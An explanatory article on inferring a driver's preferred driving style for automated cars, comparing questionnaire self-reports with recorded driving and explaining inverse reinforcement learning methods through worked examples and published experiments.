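# Learning a driver's preferred driving style by observing their behaviour

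## Driving style, and two ways of finding it out

Observing how a person drives is one way to fit an automated car to that person. Software records their driving, estimates from the recording what they care about on the road, and uses the estimate to decide how the car accelerates, follows, overtakes and gives way. The alternatives are to use a questionnaire or to give every buyer the same fixed style. Current driving functions mostly have a fixed style, set for an average driver, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving has criticised them for making the user adapt to the machine. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, repeat that criticism and add that most drivers do not know which settings they would prefer, which is a reason to observe them instead of asking.

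Suppose a driver, Marta, follows the car in front closely and overtakes often. She may drive this way because she wants to save time, enjoys the acceleration, or pays little attention to the gap. Her passenger preference (how she wants an automated car to drive her) may differ from the priorities that show in her driving, because a distance that suits her when her own foot is over the brake may frighten her when it is not. Her moral preference (how she thinks drivers ought to share out risk and harm among road users) may differ too, since she may believe that nobody ought to tailgate and still do it every morning. A recording of her commute is direct evidence of the priorities behind her driving. It is evidence of her passenger preference only if we assume that people want to be driven the way they drive, and of her moral preference only if we assume that people drive the way they think they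 should.

The idea of inferring people's priorities from their behaviour comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers' preferences through their purchases, without measuring their satisfaction. If a shopper can afford either basket A or basket B and takes A, the choice reveals a preference for A over B. The method requires consistent choices, a condition economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. A shopper who took A when B was affordable must not later take B when A is affordable. Critics have replied that an observer seldom knows what else the shopper could have had, and that tastes change between purchases. Both objections also apply to driving. When Marta sits 20 metres behind a lorry, she reveals a preference for a short gap only if a longer one was open to her, and in dense traffic other cars fill a longer gap as soon as it appears.

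A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked, in a questionnaire, a rating or a hypothetical choice. If Marta ticks a box saying that she keeps a safe distance, that is a stated preference, while the 20 metres she actually keeps are evidence of a revealed one.

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of a person's own driving, used as data for learning. A feature is a measured property of that stretch, such as the average distance to the car ahead. A reward function is a formula that scores a stretch of driving, usually as a weighted sum of features, for example by adding points for progress and subtracting points for harsh braking. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to find the reward function under which the observed driving would have been a good choice. The weights in that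 function estimate the driver's priorities.

### Measuring style from recordings

Researchers have no standard definition of driving style, but most define it as a set of habits that a driver forms over years and that changes slowly. It differs from skill, the ability to handle the car and read the traffic, so a very able driver may be cautious or reckless. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) include among these habits the choice of speed and following distance, overtaking, and the tendency to break traffic rules. Most work on automated cars places drivers on a single scale from aggressive (small gaps, high speeds) to defensive (large gaps, early braking).

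Measuring driving style requires deciding what to record. *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026), a dataset of 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people, distinguishes what the driver does with the pedals and steering wheel, what the vehicle does as a result, and the style itself, which nobody observes directly. It measures the vehicle's motion because a style score based on steering angles would partly reflect the model of car. Steering ratios differ between models, so a program could guess the model from the angle of the steering wheel at 2.3 times the rate of chance, but it could do no better than chance from the curvature of the car's path.

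The most common feature is time headway, the distance to the car in front divided by one's own speed, which shows how closely a driver tends to follow. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, Marta's 20 metres give a headway of 0.8 seconds. Time to collision divides the same distance by the speed at which the gap is closing, which shows how soon a driver would have to act. If the lorry travels at exactly Marta's speed, the gap never closes and there is no finite time to collision. A driver 60 metres behind a slower car, and gaining on it by 10 metres per second, has a gap that looks comfortable but would reach the car in six seconds at that rate.

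Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A driver who goes from coasting to braking at 3 m/s² in half a second produces a jerk of 6 m/s³, but taking two seconds reduces it to 1.5 m/s³. Haselberger, Schick and Müller describe jerk as directly linked to how comfortable a ride seems. At junctions, Basu and colleagues recorded the speed at the intersection, the average speed over the last 20 metres before it, the distance at which the driver began to brake and the highest speed through the turn. For merging, they measured the distance to the following car in the lane the driver was joining.

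These features are in metres, seconds and kilometres per hour, so they cannot be added up directly. Basu and colleagues, who had 15 students drive in a simulator, first normalised each feature across the participants, so that a value showed how far a person was from the rest of the group. They reversed the sign for speeds, since a lower speed is more defensive. They then averaged each participant's normalised features within each of four driving tasks, and averaged the four results into one defensiveness score.

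The following example shows the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose the score has only three features, and normalising means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). Jonas is another driver in the same group.

| Feature | Group average (standard deviation) | Marta | Normalised | Jonas | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
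| Time headway | 1.8 s (0.5) | 0.8 s | −2.0 | 1.6 s | −0.4 |
| Gap when merging | 20 m (8) | 12 m | −1.0 | 16 m | −0.5 |
| Speed at intersection (sign reversed) | 30 km/h (5) | 20 km/h | +2.0 | 30.5 km/h | −0.1 |
| Defensiveness score | | | −0.33 | | −0.33 |

Marta and Jonas have the same overall score, −0.33, which is slightly more aggressive than average. But Marta tailgates and creeps through crossings, perhaps because a cyclist once surprised her at one, while Jonas's driving is unremarkable everywhere. A car that always drove at −0.33 would suit Jonas but wouldn't match anything Marta does.

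In the simulator, several participants drove more defensively on one of the expressway tasks than a reference car whose driving the researchers had produced to represent the defensive end of the scale, but only two of the 15 did so on average across all tasks. The choice of features also implicitly weights the scores. Each of the two expressway tasks had four measures of the distance to the car ahead, in metres and in seconds, during following and during lane changes, so the distance a driver keeps dominates the score for those tasks. The scores are also normalised relative to this group, so zero means the group's average. Most participants were between 18 and 24, and the same driving would receive a different score among older drivers.

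### Measuring style by asking

The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory (MDSI) is a questionnaire from Israel, first published in 2004. According to *The Bulgarian Version of the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory*, the MDSI's designers adapted items from older instruments and added new ones, and the inventory has the advantage of covering good habits as well as risky ones. The original has 44 items and eight factors: risky, angry, high-velocity, anxious, dissociative (easily distracted), distress-reduction, patient, and careful. Researchers often group these into four broad styles: reckless and careless, angry and hostile, anxious, and patient and careful.

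Each item is a statement, and respondents rate how well it fits them. *DISC* (2025), a dataset on driving styles in simulated crashes, gives as examples "I enjoy the excitement of dangerous driving", which counts towards the risky factor, and "I meditate while driving", which counts towards distress reduction. In the German version that Haselberger, Schick and Müller prepared, the ratings run from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Researchers weight each item and combine the answers into one score per factor, so each respondent gets a profile of eight scores rather than a single place between aggressive and defensive. Many items concern feelings and inclinations, which don't correspond to any setting in an automated car. Someone who enjoys danger, for example, may like short gaps, fast bends, or both.

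The number of driving styles identified varies between studies. A Dutch and Belgian validation with 364 respondents found six factors instead of the original eight. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of personality traits on driving style*, tested the inventory on 296 Chinese drivers and ended with twelve items and four styles, merging anger and high speed into one.

The choice of scoring method also changes the result considerably. When Haselberger and colleagues assigned each of their 62 German participants to the factor with the highest plain score, 87% came out as careful drivers, which did not match the impressions of the co-drivers who had sat beside them. The researchers then switched to refined scores, which express how far a person lies from the average of all participants on each factor, and all six styles appeared in the sample. However, a participant who agrees only slightly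 with the risky items can now be labelled "risky" if the others agreed even less, so the label may not match the person's own answers.

Respondents to the Aggressive Driving Behavior Scale, which is narrower, report how often they speed or behave in a hostile way towards other drivers, and their answers are added into one score. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) used this score in *MAVERIC*, a system that imitates a person's driving and can make it more or less aggressive, to measure how aggressive participants considered themselves. They trained a neural network to predict the score from a compact numerical summary of the person's driving. To make the car more aggressive or more cautious, they moved that summary in the direction of a score 15 points higher or lower. They concede that the scale is a noisy measure. MAVERIC learns a person's habits from their driving but takes its meaning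 of "aggressive" from a questionnaire, so a system that seems to learn from observation alone can still rely on self-report.

### How far the answers match the driving

In the longest comparison, *Validity of the C-RDS Self-Reported Risky Driving Measure*, Simons-Morton, Li and colleagues put recorders in the cars of 42 newly licensed 16-year-olds for 18 months. They counted how often per 100 miles the forces on the car exceeded a threshold, such as 0.45 g in braking or 0.5 g in turning (1 g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²). After 6, 12 and 18 months the teenagers filled in two questionnaires. On the 19-item Checkpoints Risky Driving Scale (C-RDS), they rated from 1 (never) to 5 (always) how often in the last seven days they had driven in ways such as tailgating, weaving through slower traffic or running a light that was just turning red. The Dula Dangerous Driving Index has 28 items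 on aggressive, risky and emotional driving.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the questionnaire placed the teenagers exactly as the recorder did, and 0 that the two were unrelated. The Checkpoints scale's correlations with the recorded rate over the whole 18 months were .44, .41 and .35 at the three dates. Those for the full Dula index were lower, at .36, .27 and .25, and only the earliest was statistically significant. The index's twelve items on risky driving had higher correlations than the full index, at .40, .50 and .49. The two questionnaires correlated with each other at .74 to .85 when the teenagers answered them on the same date. The recorded driving was also steady, with correlations of .70 to .89 between one half-year and another. Each method therefore gave consistent results for the same 42 people, but the two methods agreed only in part. A correlation of .44 means that the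 answers account for about a fifth of the differences in recorded driving.

Part of the gap would exist even if every teenager answered honestly, because the Checkpoints scale and the recorder measure different things. The scale includes driving without a seat belt, after drinking, and with the radio too loud to hear a horn, none of which shows in the forces on the car. It also covers one week, while the recorder ran for months. Still, once the model included a teenager's driving so far, the answers did not help predict how that driving would change by the next date. With only 42 participants, though, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

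A larger study, *The value of self-report measures as indicators of driving behaviors* (2016), compared MDSI scores with data from in-vehicle recorders for 151 young drivers. Drivers who scored high on the risky and hostile styles showed more risky behaviour in the recordings, and those who scored high on the anxious and careful styles showed less. In a separate group of 80, drivers who reported reckless habits also drove more riskily in a simulator. The study concludes that self-reports are reliable tools for research and intervention. The associations are all in the expected direction, but that is a weaker result than predicting what a particular driver does.

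Haselberger and colleagues looked for more specific links between MDSI scores and driving behaviour. Their 62 participants drove the same 72-kilometre circuit of city, motorway and country roads in a research car, and the analysis concentrated on how they took bends. The researchers derived 180 indicators from the recordings and correlated each with the six MDSI scores, giving 1,080 correlations. Of these, 31 were significant at the strict threshold of p < .01, with sizes between about .33 and .47. Chance alone would produce about eleven at that threshold. The surplus is real but smaller than it looks, because many of the 31 are near-duplicates. Eight of them, for example, relate the anxious score to different summaries of lateral acceleration.

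The correlations were mostly with acceleration and jerk. Drivers with high risky scores accelerated and braked harder, and anxious drivers took bends with less sideways force. But the researchers' main measure of how far a driver cuts corners was related to none of the six scores at that threshold, and they concluded that the inventory cannot stand in for the details of steering. A car that has to choose a line through a bend needs to learn those details.

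A cruder form of self-report did no worse. In *Estimation of the Driving Style Based on the Users’ Activity*, drivers rated their own style on a seven-point scale after a drive, and the ratings correlated at .51 with accelerations measured by GPS and an accelerometer, sensors of the kind found in a phone. The researchers called this result poor and the self-assessment unsuccessful, while Simons-Morton and colleagues called their scale valid with a correlation of .44. They reached different verdicts because they had different purposes. A health agency comparing how common risky driving is in two districts can tolerate large errors about individuals, as long as they average out over many respondents. A car that is to drive for Marta has only her own rating to rely on, so her error can't average out.

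Self-reported and observed driving styles can disagree more sharply than a correlation suggests. *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (2025) reports that some participants in the DISC study were patient drivers according to their MDSI answers, but a model of their trajectories classed their driving as threatening, timid or reckless. This doesn't show that their answers were false, because the scenes were accidents in virtual reality, and what a person does in the second before a crash is poor evidence of how they usually drive. The model had also been validated against human observers' impressions, so the disagreement is between a driver's opinion and an approximation of other people's. There is no third measure to settle it. *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (2024) gives the lack of agreed style labels as the reason for building its dataset, in which each of 100 drivers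 has two ratings, one from themselves and one from an expert.

### Where each method goes wrong

People describe themselves favourably, which psychologists call socially desirable responding, so a sample in which 87% count as careful is to be expected. The distortion need not be deliberate, since people also misjudge their own driving when a simulator replays it to them. In *Is safety in the eye of the beholder?*, Useche, Faus and Alonso (2022) reviewed 19 studies that compared road users' reports of their own behaviour with other people's reports of it, and observed that most such work finds a systematic difference between the two. Answers to a questionnaire after the drive also depend on what the driver noticed and still remembers, and on their mood at the time. A short recall period, like the seven days of the Checkpoints scale, reduces forgetting but is more likely to cover an untypical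 week.

Recordings of driving don't depend on a driver's memory, but they cover only the trips on which the recorder runs. In DriveDNA, the median driver contributed 20 minutes of human driving with the car moving, while the ten best-represented drivers supplied 39% of the total. All the drivers had fitted their cars with an aftermarket driver-assistance device. The researchers removed every stretch on which the automation was active, which is sensible for studying human driving but leaves out the roads where a person prefers to use the automation. Those may be the roads on which an automated car will do most of its driving.

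Recordings can also give too favourable a picture of someone's driving. The German participants drove an unfamiliar Porsche Cayenne with a co-driver beside them. The researchers told them they were not being tested, but acknowledge that some may still have driven more cautiously.

Missing context is the harder problem. A driver who keeps a three-second headway may be defensive, or may be an impatient driver in fog. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, cite studies in which drivers fell back when visibility was poor, and another in which some drivers followed more closely because they were steering by the car ahead and feared losing sight of it. Anyone classifying drivers by speed and distance, without weather data, would label those who followed closely as aggressive, although they were being cautious.

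DriveDNA gives an idea of how much of what looks like driving style comes from context. Wang and colleagues found that the driving situation, speed range and vehicle together explained between 29% and 60% of the variation in simple behaviour statistics. They then tested whether a program could tell if two stretches of driving came from the same person. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.707 using simple descriptors of the motion. When they compared only stretches that matched in vehicle model, type of situation, speed range and, where it applied, headway range, the score fell to 0.550.

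That fall somewhat overstates the case, because speed and headway are themselves parts of driving style, and matching on them removes some of it. But a personal signature did survive the matching. A neural network trained to recognise drivers from the car's motion scored .935 before matching and .811 after. A program given only the windscreen video dropped from .937 to .675, probably because it had been recognising the places where people drive.

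Average headway and average jerk are easy to interpret, but they also depend on the traffic, the road and the weather. The network's internal summary is more robust, but it is hard for a car to use because nobody can tell which part of it represents a liking for short gaps. If everyone on Marta's commute drives nose to tail, her 0.8-second headway there is weak evidence of her own style until someone compares it with what other drivers do on the same road at the same hour.

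## Recovering a driver's priorities with inverse reinforcement learning

Marta keeps a 0.8-second headway, but we can't tell from that alone how much time she would have to save to accept so short a gap. She might accept it to save one second, or only to save ten. A car that drives for her needs an estimate of this trade-off, because it will meet combinations of gap and delay that she never faced. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such trade-offs by comparing what a driver did with what else she could have done at that moment.

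In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and the computer searches for behaviour that earns a high score. For driving, writing the function is the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for "driving well". Engineers who try usually adjust the function's numbers by hand until the car behaves acceptably. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) compared hand tuning with learning from an expert's demonstrations, in simulation and on a working autonomous vehicle. The learned settings gave better driving and took less of the expert's time.

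### From a recording to a plan

Software first cuts a recording of the driver's demonstrations into short trajectories, each giving the positions and speeds of the driver's car and the cars around it over time. Engineers then choose which features to measure on each trajectory, such as speed, jerk and closeness to the car ahead.

The third step is to assume that the driver favours trajectories with a high reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

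reward = w₁ × speed + w₂ × jerk + w₃ × closeness + …

A driver in a hurry would have a large positive w₁, and one who hates being thrown about would have a large negative w₂. We assume that Marta's choices look as though she calculates this sum, though she need not do it in her head, and that her weights stay the same from one moment to the next.

The fourth step finds weights under which the recorded driving scores well against the alternatives. In the fifth step, a planner in the car generates trajectories that the car could take in each new situation, uses these weights to score them, and drives the best one.

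The weights can capture only preferences about the features the engineers chose. If no feature marks a crossing, the algorithm can fit Marta's slow approach to crossings only by lowering the weight on speed everywhere, and the car may then drive too slowly on the motorway.

### Copying the actions instead

In imitation learning, a program learns from pairs of situation and action (for example, 20 metres behind a lorry at 90 km/h, foot lightly on the accelerator) to predict the action from the situation, without the weights or the planning. MAVERIC, the system that makes an imitated style more or less aggressive, works this way, as do many end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns camera images into steering and pedal commands.

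Imitation is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning because it needs no list of features and no model of how traffic would have responded to a different action, but its errors compound. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge of the road, where the program has few examples because the human driver was seldom there. Its next prediction is therefore worse, and after several steps the car may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. A planner with a reward function can still score ways back into the lane, provided its weights are still valid there.

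Abbeel and Ng compared inverse reinforcement learning with direct copying in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares. They divided the grid into 64 regions, placed rewards in a few of them, and used an expert program that knew the rewards to supply the demonstrations. The copying program repeated the expert's move on every square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. Inverse reinforcement learning came close to the expert's score with far fewer demonstrations than the copying program needed. However, the test favoured inverse reinforcement learning, because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the learner had, and the copying program could not generalise from one square to another, as a modern neural network can.

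### Matching the averages

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Abbeel and Ng summarise a policy by its feature averages, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates on an average drive, with later moments counting for slightly less. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the average reward is the same weighted sum of the feature averages. A car whose feature averages equal Marta's therefore earns the same average reward as she does by her own standard, whatever her weights are, so nobody needs to know how she values a second against a metre.

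Feature matching looks for a policy whose average feature values match the demonstrator's. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and builds a collection. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, works out the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a small margin. An engineer can then pick one policy from the collection, or the program can mix several by choosing one at random at the start of each drive. Such a mixture can match the demonstrator's averages even if none of its policies drives like the demonstrator.

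Abbeel and Ng prove that if the averages differ by at most a small amount ε, the scores also differ by at most ε, for any true weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. The guarantee covers only the score, and they note that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's actual reward function.

They also calculate how many demonstrations are enough for the guarantee. The number is (2k/e²) × ln(2k/δ), where k is the number of features, e is the allowed error on averages scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the allowed failure rate. For 15 features, an error of 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, this is about 19,000 demonstrations. That figure is a worst case, and their driving experiment used one demonstration per style.

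In that experiment, one of the two researchers drove on a simulated three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible, and the "middle lane" driver stayed in the middle and ignored the other cars. Fifteen features described which lane or verge the car was in and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. The table shows the share of time that the human and the learned policy each spent in collision and in the right lane, along with the weight the algorithm put on collisions.

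| Style | In collision, human | In collision, learned | Right lane, human | Right lane, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.009 |

The weights mostly make sense. The nice driver's weight is negative, the nasty driver's is strongly positive, and the weight for the driver who ignored other cars is close to zero. The policy learned from the nasty driver hits about as many cars as that driver did but spends noticeably more time in the right lane.

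The experiment is weak evidence about driving style. The simulated car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and the only choice was which lane or verge it drove on, so speed and braking, two of the main things that distinguish Marta from other drivers, could not vary. The researchers also chose each final policy by looking through the candidates from 30 rounds, so they did part of the matching themselves. The experiment did show that two minutes of driving can be enough to tell very different priorities apart.

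### Maximum entropy

Many policies can have the same feature averages, so feature matching does not determine which one to choose. It also handles inconsistent behaviour poorly. If Marta sometimes waits and sometimes cuts in under identical conditions, a reward function can make both choices optimal only by scoring them equally.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by giving every possible trajectory a probability. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the driver's feature averages. They chose the set with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no preference that the averages don't require. For example, if Marta could pass the lorry on either of two identical stretches of road, the averages don't show which she prefers, so the method gives both equal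 probability.

When the outcome of each action is certain, the probabilities always take the same form:

P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores two points more is about 7.4 times as likely. The model assumes that drivers usually make good choices but occasionally make poor ones, so it can still fit a driver who has an occasional lapse.

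Earlier methods applied a similar rule to each decision instead of the whole trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turning. A rule for single decisions splits the probability evenly at the first fork and again at the second, so the route with its own first turning gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The rule for whole trajectories gives each route a third.

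Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recorded driving as probable as possible. The computer starts with arbitrary weights and improves them in small steps, following the gradient, which gives the direction in which the probability rises fastest. For each weight, the gradient is

(average of the feature in the recorded driving) − (average of the feature that the model expects)

If Marta's average recorded speed is higher than the model predicts with its current weights, the fitting procedure increases the weight on speed. When the predicted and recorded averages match for every feature, the gradient is zero and fitting stops, so the maximum entropy method also matches features. If each action has only one possible outcome, the objective has no lower local maxima where fitting could get stuck.

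### Ten mornings behind a lorry

The following example uses invented numbers. On ten mornings Marta catches up with a slow lorry. She can stay behind it, wait for a large gap and pass, or cut into a small gap at once. Each option has two features, the delay in seconds and a closeness score that rises as the distances to other cars shrink. Since she presumably dislikes both, it is easier to work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

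cost = a × delay + b × closeness, and P(option) = exp(−cost) / Z

| Option | Delay | Closeness | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 s | 1 | 2 |
| Wait and pass | 5 s | 2 | 5 |
| Cut in | 0 s | 4 | 3 |

Two equations are enough to find the weights in a case this small. Dividing one probability by another cancels Z, and taking the natural logarithm of the result removes the exponential, leaving the difference between two costs.

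Marta waits 2.5 times as often as she stays. The cost of staying is 10a + b and the cost of waiting is 5a + 2b, so

5a − b = ln(5/2) = 0.916

She waits 1.67 times as often as she cuts in, which costs 4b, so

2b − 5a = ln(5/3) = 0.511

Adding the two equations gives b = 1.427, and putting that into the first gives a = 0.469. The weights are therefore about 0.47 per second of delay and 1.43 per unit of closeness. As a check, these weights give costs of 6.13 for staying, 5.21 for waiting and 5.72 for cutting in. The exponentials of minus these costs are 0.0022, 0.0055 and 0.0033. Dividing each by their sum, about 0.011, gives back the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

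Following the gradient gives the same weights. Marta's average delay is 4.5 seconds and her average closeness is 2.4. With both weights at zero, the model picks each option a third of the time, so its expected delay is 5 seconds and its expected closeness is 2.33. Marta loses less time than the model, so the delay weight goes up. She also gets slightly closer, so the closeness weight at first drops below zero, as if she enjoyed being near other cars. After one step of a tenth of the gradient, the weights are 0.05 and −0.007. But now that delay is penalised, the model cuts in too often, and its expected closeness rises to 2.59. The closeness weight then climbs, and both weights converge.

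The most useful result is the ratio of the weights, 1.43 to 0.47, which means that one unit of closeness is worth about 3 seconds to Marta. Cutting in is two units closer than waiting, so the model predicts that she will prefer it once waiting would lose her more than about 6 seconds. Behind a slower lorry, where waiting would lose her 8 seconds and staying 16, the same weights give probabilities of 69% for cutting in, 28% for waiting and 3% for staying. A planner that always takes the most probable option would cut in there, although none of Marta's demonstrations were behind such a lorry.

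The size of the weights mainly reflects how consistent Marta's choices are. If she had stayed three times and waited four, the weights would be 0.17 and 0.58. If she had stayed once and waited six times, they would be 0.86 and 2.48. A difference of one morning either way changes the weights severalfold, but their ratio only moves between 3.3 and 2.9 seconds. A planner that picks the option with the lowest weighted total needs only the ratio. With the original weights, it would wait behind the first lorry and then pass every time, even though Marta cuts in on three mornings out of ten.

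Two weights can fit any mixture of these three options, provided that she uses all of them, so the perfect fit is no evidence that Marta trades seconds against closeness. The slower lorry would test the model, which would be wrong if she still waited most of the time.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues first used the method to model drivers' choice of routes, not how they handle the car. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and split them into about 13,000 trips. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, which they described by 22 features such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. They fitted one set of weights for all the drivers, using a fifth of the usable trips, and kept the rest for testing.

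The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route and 75.3% and 77.3% for the two rival learning methods. The moderate gain over the fastest-route model suggests that travel time alone explains most of taxi drivers' route choices. As with the lorry, the researchers expressed the learned costs in seconds of driving, here by setting the cost of a mile of interstate to the time it takes at 65 miles per hour. On that scale, each additional road segment adds 1.4 seconds on top of the cost of its length.

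### Why continuous driving needs approximations

In the lorry example, Z had three terms. A real driver can vary the pedals and the wheel continuously, so Z covers infinitely many trajectories. Even if the driver could only choose among five levels of acceleration every tenth of a second, a five-second manoeuvre would have 5⁵⁰ possible trajectories (a 35-digit number), which is too many to write out.

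On a road map, Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing every route. It works backwards from the destination and stores one running sum at each junction, so the work grows with the number of junctions instead of the number of routes. This requires a finite list of places. For a car moving on a plane, it takes six numbers to describe the position, direction, velocity and rate of turning. Dividing the range of each number into 20 steps gives 64 million combinations, without including other vehicles.

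Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided summing over everything the driver could have done by considering only small changes to what the driver did. Suppose Marta's cost for following the lorry at a gap of g metres is A × g for lost time plus B / g for danger, and she keeps a gap of 20 metres. If no slightly longer or shorter gap would lower her cost, the slope of the cost curve at 20 metres, A − B/20², must be zero, so B is 400 times A.

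Real demonstrations scatter around the best gap, so the slope is never exactly zero at all of them. Levine and Koltun's formula gives a reward function a higher score when the slope at each demonstration is small, meaning that the driver could have gained little from a slight change. The score also rises when the curve bends sharply there, so that larger changes would have reduced her reward a lot. Levine and Koltun use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution around each demonstration with a bell curve, for which the sum has a simple formula.

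The experiment used a driving simulator with pedals and steering, and sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive driver who drove fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. The features were speed, distance from the lane centre, and position in front of, behind or beside other cars. The evaluation compared the learned driving with demonstrations the program had not seen. "Close" in the table means within two car lengths.

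| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time close behind others | Time close in front of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |
| | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |

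Levine and Koltun conclude that the learned driving closely resembles the human driving. The learned aggressive driver does closely resemble the human one in speed and following, but the learned tailgater is 18 km/h slower than the human one and never gets in front of another car. The learned evasive driver spends 60% longer close behind other cars than the human one. The three styles remain easy to tell apart, but a person might well notice such differences in a car that was supposed to drive like them.

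The researchers stress that, by looking only at small changes, the method can learn from how a skilled driver takes each bend without being misled by a poorly chosen route. The same property is a drawback when Marta is behind the lorry. If she cuts in, the method compares that with cutting in a little earlier or a little wider, never with staying where she was, so it can learn how she cuts in but can't directly use the fact that she chose to. It also needs features that change smoothly, so it handles collisions poorly, because they either happen or don't.

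### Highway drivers in real cars

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, applied the method to recorded highway driving by real people instead of simulated styles. They focused on comfort, which varies between users, since one may like sporty acceleration and another a relaxed ride. Setting the many parameters by hand for each user is slow and error-prone, so they proposed that the user drive the car manually for a while. They described a driver's style through quantities such as acceleration, distance to other cars and speed during lane changes, and expressed it as a cost function, a weighted sum of features of the trajectory.

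One method represents each trajectory as a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, so that a computer can improve it by adjusting a limited set of numbers. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) describes how the fitting avoids summing over all trajectories. The program finds the single best spline under the current weights and measures its features. It treats these as the model's expected averages, compares them with the recorded averages, adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats the search.

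That shortcut is accurate if a driver nearly always chooses something close to the best option, but it fits Marta badly. Her averages behind the lorry were 4.5 seconds and 2.4 units of closeness, and none of her three options has those values. If an intermediate manoeuvre existed, the fitting would favour weights that make it the best one, and the car would always do something that Marta never does. Huang and colleagues object more generally that human driving may be imperfect or have several equally good solutions, and that a single best trajectory represents neither case. They add that searching for that trajectory can take a long time.

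The main result was that the learned cost functions reproduced different driving styles. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) report in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* that the method achieved distinct average acceleration and jerk for two users. Kuderer and his co-authors concluded from this that a system can learn a separate policy for each user. This was a considerable step for a method that had mostly produced exaggerated styles in simulators. With only two users, the result shows that the method can work, but not how often it would.

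Average acceleration and jerk also leave out much of a driver's style. Two drivers with the same averages could still change lanes at different moments or leave different gaps when they do. The result shows how well the car reproduces a style, but not whether either user would have enjoyed the ride as a passenger.

### Scoring a handful of candidates

Later work on driving has largely kept the exponential rule of 2008 and changed how the computer estimates Z. Huang and colleagues replace the infinite set of trajectories with a small sample. They assume that a driver considers only a few plans at any moment, each of which keeps the lane or changes to the left or right and ends at a somewhat higher or lower speed. Their program combines up to three lanes with eleven target speeds, from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above, and draws a smooth five-second curve for each combination.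 Z then has at most 33 terms, and the fitting works as it did for the lorry. Unlike Levine and Koltun's method, this one compares staying in the lane with changing lanes.

The driver never drove the candidate trajectories, so the program has to simulate what would have happened in each. It starts the surrounding cars at their recorded positions and moves them along their recorded paths. If a candidate trajectory leaves one of them too little room, the program uses a standard car-following formula to make that car brake. The learned weights therefore depend partly on how well this formula predicts other drivers' behaviour. If the simulated cars brake too gently, cutting in seems harmless, and a driver who chose not to cut in seems more timid than she was.

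Their features cover speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk, the risk in front and behind, collisions, and the braking the driver forces on others. The risk in front is exp(−headway), with headway in seconds. It is 0.45 at Marta's headway of 0.8 seconds, 0.20 at 1.6 seconds and 0.09 at 2.4 seconds, so the first additional 0.8 seconds removes more than twice as much risk as the second. The researchers chose the shape of this curve, and the fitting determines only how much weight it gets.

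They fixed the weight on collisions at −10 instead of learning it, because this made the model more accurate. Fixing it probably helped because ordinary recordings contain hardly any collisions, and when all drivers avoid them, it is hard to infer how much worse a collision is than a hard stop.

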